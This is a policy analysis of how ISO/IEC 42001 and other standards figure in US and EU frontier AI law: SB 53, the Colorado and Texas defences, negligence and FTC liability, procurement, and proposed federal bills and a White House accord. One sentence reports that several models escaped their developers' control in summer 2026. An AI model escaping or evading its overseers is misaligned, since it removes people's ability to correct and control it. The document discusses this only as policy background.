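The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The institute thinks the current frameworks still have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. xAI's revised framework lacks quantitative thresholds. The new governance section in Google's framework doesn't identify who can block a deployment, as the GovAI researcher also noted.

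An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help with the audits and the assignment of authority, but not with the thresholds. The institute credits Anthropic, the only one of these companies whose certificate is documented above, with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits. One company is too few to tell whether certification contributed to that, and a company that takes documentation seriously would probably do both anyway.

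### Whether the laws changed practice

The dates suggest that, on standards, the laws mostly codified what companies already did. Anthropic's certificate predates both SB 53 and the final EU Code. All five frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison date from April to September 2025, and the latest, Google's, came out a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years".

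Lawmakers also seem to have based their rules on industry practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. If a legislature copies what companies already do, the companies will comply without changing much, so their compliance isn't evidence that the law works.

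Government pressure did affect whether companies published frameworks at all. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Google was the third, on 17 May 2024, four days before sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks. Most of the other nine therefore came after that promise. That voluntary promise probably changed more than any later clause on which standards a framework should include.

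The clearest sign of SB 53's standards clause having an effect is xAI's sentence of December 2025, which lists its three examples in the same order as the statute. OpenAI's paragraph on ISO 42001 may be another, since it appears in a document written to meet legal requirements. In both cases, the visible change is in the wording of the developer's document. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described SB 53's transparency measures as "evidence-generating". On standards, the evidence so far consists of a few sentences that outsiders can hardly test.

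The companies may have done more internally than their publications show. The phrase "informed by" would be accurate whether someone at OpenAI had gone through ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause and reorganised its internal audits, or a lawyer had read the standard once and changed nothing. Internal audit reports and management reviews could distinguish the two cases, but companies keep these private unless a regulator or a court obtains them.

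## Standards in court and before regulators

Lawsuits and investigations can reveal developers' private internal records. They can also give a voluntary standard legal weight, because a judge deciding whether a company was careful will look for a benchmark. Legislators in Colorado and Texas tried to define in advance the legal benefit of following a framework. Neither state wrote its law for frontier models, and only the Texas law has taken effect.

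### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI Act named ISO/IEC 42001 and made it part of a statutory defence. The act was about discrimination by high-risk systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a company facing the attorney general in court had to prove two things. It had to have discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" one of the following:

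- the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001
- another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI, if its standards were substantially equivalent to the act's requirements or stricter
- any framework that the attorney general designated

Because the first item joins the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would have covered only half of it. The company would still have had to prove that it complied with the NIST framework, for which no certificate exists. A separate rule for companies that deploy high-risk systems used "or". It required a risk management programme that was reasonable given the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and the company's own size and uses of AI. That rule was closer to a duty to consider standards than to a defence.

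A company that met every condition could use the defence only against the attorney general. The act did not affect other claims, so a rejected job applicant who sued under a different anti-discrimination law would not have had to overcome the defence.

Few frontier developers would have needed the defence. Legislators removed the documentation duties that the original bill placed on developers of general-purpose models. The amended text also exempted chat systems that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless the system was a substantial factor in one of the listed decisions. Birch, the imagined developer that sells only a general assistant, would probably have been exempt, but the act would have applied to Alder's tool for ranking job applicants.

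Colorado never enforced its original AI Act. Legislators postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programmes and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, so both passages that named ISO/IEC 42001 are gone. Instead of a defence, a company gets notice of a violation and 60 days to cure it, as Byte Back (2026) notes. Good internal audits might help a company fix a problem sooner, but they don't extend the 60 days.

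As of early December 2026, the replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Enforcement may start later, since xAI sued in April over the 2024 act and the state suspended enforcement (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

### The Texas defence

Texas's act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who does business in the state or develops or deploys an AI system there. According to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, few entities are likely to fall outside it. The act therefore covers frontier developers, but the bans that apply to companies depend on intent. For example, a company may not build a system intended to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The act does not cover catastrophic risk from a model that nobody meant to be dangerous.

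The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* protects a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review process. An internal review process counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with" NIST's generative AI profile (a companion to its main framework) or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

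Lawyers disagree about how to read this clause. DLA Piper (2025) treats substantial compliance as a separate safe harbour, which would protect a company that follows a framework even if it had discovered nothing. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition attached to discovering the violation. The grammar favours the second reading, because the clause ends with "an internal review process", which makes sense only as a way of discovering something.

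The Texas act doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard very likely qualifies. Colorado's legislators evidently considered it a risk management framework, since they listed it and then referred to "another" recognised risk management framework. Their reading is sensible, but it doesn't bind a Texas court, and someone could still object that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard and not a risk management framework.

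Suppose a marketing team at Alder releases a chat character that urges users to spray-paint Alder's logo on public buildings. The character violates the act because it intentionally encourages crime. Alder finds the character in its yearly internal audit under ISO/IEC 42001, and the attorney general also hears about it.

1. The attorney general has to notify Alder in writing and wait 60 days. If Alder removes the character, documents what it did and changes its internal policies in that time, the attorney general can't sue, and Alder doesn't need the defence.
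2. If a court finds that the violation was one Alder could not cure, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000. Alder would now rely on its internal review.
3. Alder has to show that the review discovered the violation and that it substantially complied with a recognised framework. Its certificate covers the chat service, so it is good evidence. The act doesn't define "substantially", however, and the attorney general would ask how a well-run company had released the character in the first place.

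If a user had complained or a testing team had found the character, Alder would have been protected without following a framework, and so would Birch, which follows no management standard. Cedar does no internal audits, so it couldn't claim to have discovered anything through one, regardless of what its website says about ISO/IEC 42001.

The example is contrived because the defence depends on discovering a violation, while the bans depend on intent, and a company usually already knows what it intended. The defence is even less useful for the harms that frontier laws address. If a stranger used Alder's model to attack a hospital, the act wouldn't make Alder liable for the misuse. The victims would sue Alder for negligence instead, and the Texas defence wouldn't help because it applies only in actions by the attorney general.

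### Custom as evidence of care

A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) notes that California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The rule doesn't mention standards, but courts let both sides use industry practice as evidence. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, following an industry's custom is evidence that a company was careful, and departing from it in a way that adds risk is evidence that it wasn't, though neither decides the case.

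The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey, and neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warnings. The owner lost even though most tug companies didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires.

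It is also doubtful whether frontier developers customarily follow ISO/IEC 42001. Some don't mention it in their frameworks, so Birch's decision not to adopt it would be weak evidence against Birch. A plaintiff would have a stronger case by showing that Birch skipped a biological weapons test that every competitor runs. SB 53 makes this easier to show because it requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks, which a plaintiff's lawyer can compare.

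Hand also proposed a rough formula for reasonable care in a 1947 case. A defendant should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a test costs $5 million and would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, so a careful company runs the test. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Alder could decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance was acceptable, get the right manager to approve this, and skip the test, but a jury wouldn't have to accept Alder's criteria. In practice, nobody knows P for such a disaster even to within a factor of ten, so the two sides would argue over it instead of calculating.

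Alder's records could hurt it in such a case. A risk assessment showing that managers had considered the test and rejected it as too expensive would help Alder pass a certification audit, but it would also prove that Alder had foreseen the risk.

### Negligence after SB 53

The California Legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53 that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. A finding doesn't create a duty, so an injured person couldn't sue for a breach of it. But the sentence resembles the Hand formula for negligence, and a plaintiff could cite it against a developer that argued California expected only transparency.

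The act also rules out that argument, because its duties add to those under other laws and don't limit existing rights or remedies. A developer could publish a framework that meets the act's requirements, follow it fully and still be negligent, for instance because the framework's thresholds were too lax.

A developer could be worse off in court for breaking its framework than for having a poor one. California courts presume negligence when a defendant has broken a statute and the breach caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. If Alder's framework promised a yearly ISO/IEC 42001 audit and Alder skipped it before a disaster, the victims could argue for the presumption, but they would have trouble showing that the audit would have prevented the disaster. They would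 have a much stronger argument if Alder had broken a promise to test the model or restrict access to it.

Another California law, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (DLA Piper, 2025). The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability. Without that defence, a case against a developer is likely to depend more on what its staff knew and did, and management records are useful for showing this.

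Scholars disagree about how courts should judge frontier developers. In a 2024 RAND primer on tort liability for large-scale AI damage, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey find that developers already face substantial exposure, particularly if they release models without rigorous safety procedures and industry-leading practices. "Industry-leading" is more demanding than customary, so a standard that any software company can meet wouldn't qualify.

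Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) considers treating AI developers more like doctors, whom courts mostly judge by the customs of their profession. If courts did this and certification became customary, following ISO/IEC 42001 would protect a developer much better than custom protected the tug owner. Choi doesn't think AI is ready for that and favours strict liability for now. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also argues for strict liability, because he considers training and deploying the most advanced systems abnormally dangerous. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so a certificate wouldn't help it avoid liability.

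### California's rule on audit evidence

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate expert AI auditors, called independent verification organisations. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The act doesn't create liability solely for failing to comply with a standard.

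An early version of SB 813 was far more generous to developers. Private bodies would have certified developers' "heightened care", a term used in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. A court would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, as the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Legislators dropped the presumption, and the final rule is close to what a court would probably have done anyway.

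The act may still help ISO standards, because the audits it covers examine internal controls, processes and systems, roughly as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating auditors, and it must consider existing standards from national and international bodies. It could identify ISO/IEC 42001, or ISO/IEC 42006 for the auditors themselves. Until the agency identifies a standard, the rule has nothing to apply to, although a court could admit an ISO audit under the ordinary rules of evidence.

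Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it because national and international AI standards were still developing. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, but if they do, the audit can be "relevant" evidence for either side. If an audit listed five weaknesses and Alder fixed none of them, it would be strong evidence for the plaintiff.

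### False claims about standards

A false claim about a standard can be unlawful even if nobody gets hurt. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the commission asks whether a claim would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. States have similar laws. These laws cover cases that SB 53's narrower ban doesn't, such as a small developer's false claims or a false certificate for a billing system.

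The commission has acted on such claims before. In 2016 Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sells software to dentists, agreed to pay $250,000 over claims that its product provided industry-standard encryption, when it used a weaker method than the one NIST recommends. In 2020 the commission settled with SkyMed, a travel emergency company that had displayed a "HIPAA Compliance" seal on its website for nearly five years. The seal falsely implied that someone had checked the company's compliance with the federal health privacy law.

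Cedar's statement that it is "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" is much like SkyMed's seal. Alder's statement about its certificate is true, but it could also be deceptive if the rest of the page implied that the certificate covered more than the chat service.

Certifiers can also face enforcement action. TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals to websites, paid $200,000 in a settlement announced in 2014, after the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had skipped its promised yearly rechecks more than 1,000 times. An ISO/IEC 42001 certification body that advertised annual audits and didn't carry them out could face the same charge.

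### Contracts and public purchasing

A customer can make ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory for a developer by contract, even where no law requires it. If the developer promises to keep its certificate and then lets it lapse, the customer can claim for breach without proving that the developer was careless. Depending on the contract, the customer may also be able to terminate it.

It is hard to tell how common such clauses are. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* says that ISO/IEC 42001 has become "a vendor requirement in enterprise buying reviews", but Bright Defense sells compliance services and names no buyer. Microsoft has asked for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, through its supplier assurance programme, from some suppliers whose AI systems have sensitive uses. SB 53 does not require Microsoft itself to have this certification.

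Public buyers have less freedom. Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, an authority that asks bidders for quality assurance certificates must refer to systems based on European standards. It must also recognise equivalent certificates from other member states and accept other proof from a bidder that couldn't get a certificate in time through no fault of its own. CEN's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 should make the standard easier to cite in a tender. Birch might still win the contract without a certificate if it could document equivalent measures and show why it couldn't get one, but choosing not to follow the standard wouldn't be a good enough reason.

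Purchasing rules can give a standard legal force, as American defence contracts show. The Department of Defense requires many contractors to implement NIST 800-171, the security requirements on which xAI bases its own security. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. If a government agency required ISO/IEC 42001 in its contracts for AI models, falsely claiming to conform could become just as expensive.

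A contract can also specify the scope of certification, which SB 53 leaves to the developer. A bank buying access to Alder's model could require a certificate that covers the model's training and release, and ask for the statement of applicability and the latest audit report. Alder might refuse, but the bank would still learn what the certificate leaves out.

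## Proposals to give standards binding force

A customer can require certification in its contract with a developer, but only a government can require it of every frontier developer. Three bills before the US Congress would create a federal regulator for frontier AI. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on audits and internal controls. These proposals rely mainly on standards that have not yet been written, rather than on ISO/IEC 42001.

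### The defence of disclosure and its critics

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, recommended "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its harms. The experts favoured more transparency because outsiders knew little about what developers did, and because openness could improve accountability, competition and public trust. They also warned that early regulatory choices shape what comes later.

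This is a good argument for SB 53's loose clause on standards. If California had required everyone to follow ISO/IEC 42001, the published frameworks would probably look much more alike. Readers might never have learned that Google measures its security against RAND's levels while xAI uses a NIST document for government contractors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, praised its "adaptability and flexible framework".

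Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the opposite case in November 2025 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It argued that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from saying, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The law also has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, and it doesn't require a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market to reduce that risk.

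ARI is right about the text, though no large developer has published anything close to that sentence. A company that did would embarrass itself and give evidence to anyone who later sued it for negligence. ARI's complaint that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy is better supported. In June 2026 xAI removed from its framework two numerical limits that could have blocked a release, and SB 53 gave California no power to make xAI keep them.

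The expert report contains passages that support both sides. ARI cites the report's statement that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its call for independent verification. Cuéllar has since co-written *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53.

ARI wants federal agencies to have the authority to start formal standard-setting and require companies to follow the resulting standards. These could draw on the best practices in companies' existing commitments and include minimum safety measures. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and many other groups wrote to the Senate asking that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards, with mandatory independent audits. Encode also signed, a year after praising SB 53's flexibility. The two positions are compatible, since a state can start with disclosure and Congress can go further. The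 letter also followed a summer in which several models had escaped their developers' control.

Some in industry think SB 53 already goes too far. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that regulating how companies develop AI risks squeezing out startups. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write recent state laws, including SB 53, into federal law and bar states from adding their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress copied SB 53's clause on standards, the term "international standards" would be as vague in federal law as it is in California's.

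### The FRONTIER Act

Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a loose reference could become a rule. A large developer would have to publish how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". SB 53 has a similar clause, but the House bill drops the word "standards". The bill uses the same four nouns in its clauses on yearly audits and on the minimum requirements for outside assessments, and none of these clauses names ISO or NIST.

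ISO/IEC 42001 could still count as a framework if a developer could show that it was widely accepted. The wording is stricter than California's in one respect, because a developer would have to explain how it "carries out" the incorporating, which is harder to do if it incorporates nothing. Birch, which considered ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it, would have to point to other practices it had adopted.

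The main difference is that officials could add detail to the clause:

1. Within 180 days of the act becoming law, an Under Secretary of Commerce would issue minimum requirements for the frameworks. These have to address every item on the bill's list, including the one on national and international approaches, and the Under Secretary has to review them every year.
2. Each large developer would publish a framework that meets the bill's requirements, and comply with it.
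3. An outside auditor with no financial stake in the developer would check every year whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, and assess its internal controls.
4. For the very largest developers, an independent verification organisation with a federal licence would also assess whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. It would report at least every six months.

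In the first step, the Under Secretary could require developers to list each standard they follow, with its edition and scope. It is less certain that the Under Secretary could make ISO/IEC 42001 itself compulsory, but the power to set minimum requirements is a much better basis for doing so than anything in SB 53.

The third step is close to what a certification body does for ISO/IEC 42001, except that the auditor checks the company against the company's own framework. A high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report must be published within 30 days, whereas companies can keep ISO audit reports private. The fourth step is to assess whether the result is safe enough, which an ISO auditor doesn't do.

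Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose Alder's next model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If a verifier simply multiplied, the expected loss would be $1 billion and the model would pass easily, though many people would find that chance of disaster unacceptable. Still, ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such test, and the bill would have someone other than Alder do the calculation.

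Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes this combination of one public standard and competing verifiers because the bill doesn't fix a single testing method in law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two original sponsors, supported an earlier draft, arguing that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, made a similar argument about adapting to changes in the technology.

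Developers might choose the most lenient verifier. To discourage this, the bill requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers an incentive to be strict, but for a catastrophic risk, revocation could come too late.

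The bill sets the same maximum penalty as California, $1 million per violation, but counts each day as a separate violation. If Alder went 90 days without the required audit, it could owe up to $90 million. The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's because it covers only knowingly false statements in the reports that accompany new models. The ban would not cover Cedar's false claim to be "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" if the claim appeared only in Cedar's framework, though the yearly auditor might notice that Cedar had no internal audits.

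ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that the July text would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a criticism that matters for standards, because a weak office would struggle to write good requirements in 180 days.

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and contains "no binding federal safety standards". Developers would therefore still have to explain their approach to standards under California law, as well as under any federal law that requires it.

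### MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before each release. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing. In a licensing system, whatever developers must show to get approval becomes the standard in practice. Certification to an AI management standard could help with the paperwork, but it wouldn't show that a model was safe to release.

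The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the most direct answer to ARI's criticism. It would require models to meet safety standards set by the government and would place government evaluators inside the companies. Jacobs gave the reason in a press release: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The release also says that states could adopt stronger rules.

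The draft gives much of this power to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as part of NIST. CAISI could require a developer to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. No ISO management standard contains limits like these. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If courts treated this as strict liability, developers could not defend themselves by showing that they had followed a standard.

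| Proposal | Who would set the standard | Who would check | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce officials, for frameworks; the bill itself, for acceptable risk | Outside auditors and licensed verifiers | Civil penalties; emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | The government could block a dangerous model |
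| MONITOR Act | The approval process | Independent verifiers | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Government evaluators inside companies | Civil penalties; the government could block release |
| White House accord | Minimum standards for internal controls, due in January 2027 | Internal teams and outside auditors | No legal penalty under the accord |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, developers wouldn't have to meet most of its requirements until the end of 2028. Congress is unlikely to pass any of the three bills before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

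Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill for Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could even make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is thus a poor guide to how much binding regulation the company supports.

### The White House accord

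Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president stressed at the launch that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The White House has nevertheless considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

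*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the date for board reviews also falls that month. The companies will therefore choose their auditors up to a month before the standards for the audits are known. Until then, an auditor could use the company's own framework or an existing text such as ISO/IEC 42001.

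Auditors have raised the related problem of who oversees their own work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, whose certification arm issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules for auditors would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, and Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, but the question is still fair. ISO/IEC 42006 and accreditation already partly answer it, although neither requires an auditor to be able to judge a biological weapons test.

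The phrase "internal controls" comes from financial auditing, whose history suggests how a management standard could become the norm without any law naming it. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US regulators required listed companies to assess their financial controls against a suitable, recognised framework. They didn't prescribe one, but nearly all companies chose COSO, written by a group of accounting and auditing associations. If the January standards required a "recognised" system of AI controls, ISO/IEC 42001 would be well placed to become the usual choice, since it is already on sale and auditors know it.

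### Standards written for frontier models

A standard for frontier models would have to cover what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the company, such as how to test for dangerous capabilities and when to stop. Most work so far is guidance. In January 2025, NIST published a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, its guidelines on misuse of powerful general models. They cover measuring the risk, protecting model weights from theft and managing misuse before release. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on similar subjects, and the OpenAI-backed initiative Appia is working on assessment criteria. The European Commission has not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

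OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November 2026. They called for standards that keep people in control, and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. The exchange helps explain why committees find it easier to agree on familiar things like internal audits and job descriptions than on capability limits, since two leading developers can't agree on how to measure the capability they want to limit.

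### Whether to make a management standard binding

US regulators have made an ISO management standard compulsory before. Since February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required medical device makers to follow ISO 13485, their industry's quality management standard, along with some additional requirements. The rule refers specifically to the 2016 edition. Manufacturers don't need a certificate, and having one doesn't exempt them from FDA inspections. Congress could direct a regulator to do the same with ISO/IEC 42001.

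Binding standards would give companies certainty by replacing phrases such as "international standards" with a numbered list of requirements, each of which an auditor could check. Audit firms like Desai's have an interest in this argument, but it is also the best answer to ARI's complaint that nobody verifies what companies promise. Cedar, which has no AI policy and no internal audits, would fail an audit in the first week.

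An American rule based on ISO/IEC 42001 would not give developers one rule for both the United States and the EU, because the EU has rejected the standard for its own quality management duty. The case for a single rule across countries is still strong in principle. Europe and China have both adopted the standard's text unchanged, and the FDA replaced its own quality rules partly to align them with other countries'. Trade associations often ask for uniformity, but the current American dispute is about states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), for example, describes a campaign for one set of rules within the United States.

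Slow revision is a weaker objection to making management standards binding than to making testing methods binding. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, which would be far too slow for a list of model evaluations. Fathom's argument against freezing a testing method in law fully applies to such a list. A requirement to name a responsible manager or fix the cause of a failure goes out of date much more slowly. ISO/IEC 42001 could remain usable for years because it contains so little about how to test a model.

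The objection about who writes the standard is harder to dismiss. Corporate Europe Observatory raised it about JTC 21, and the European Ombudsman found no maladministration there but encouraged more openness. The groups that wrote to the Senate want the government to set the standards, so a text from an ISO committee would not satisfy them. A regulator could partly answer the objection by consulting the public before adopting the standard and changing the clauses it found too weak, as the FDA did with its additions to ISO 13485. But each change would make the rule less consistent with those of other countries.

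The most serious objection is that a process requirement does not limit the risk from a model. ARI makes essentially the same criticism of SB 53. If Congress required every large developer to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 for its work on frontier models, Alder would extend its certificate from the chat service to training and hire more auditors. Birch would spend perhaps a year writing policies and a statement of applicability, even if its capability thresholds were already stricter than Alder's. Neither company would have to tighten its thresholds, and Alder could still release a model that Birch would withhold.

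The FDA avoids this problem because ISO 13485 is only one part of its system. It separately reviews the safety and effectiveness of the riskiest devices, however good the manufacturer's quality system is. The July version of the FRONTIER Act similarly separates the yearly compliance audit from the verifier's judgment on risk. ISO/IEC 42001 could cover much of the audit of internal controls, leaving the verifier more time to examine the model.
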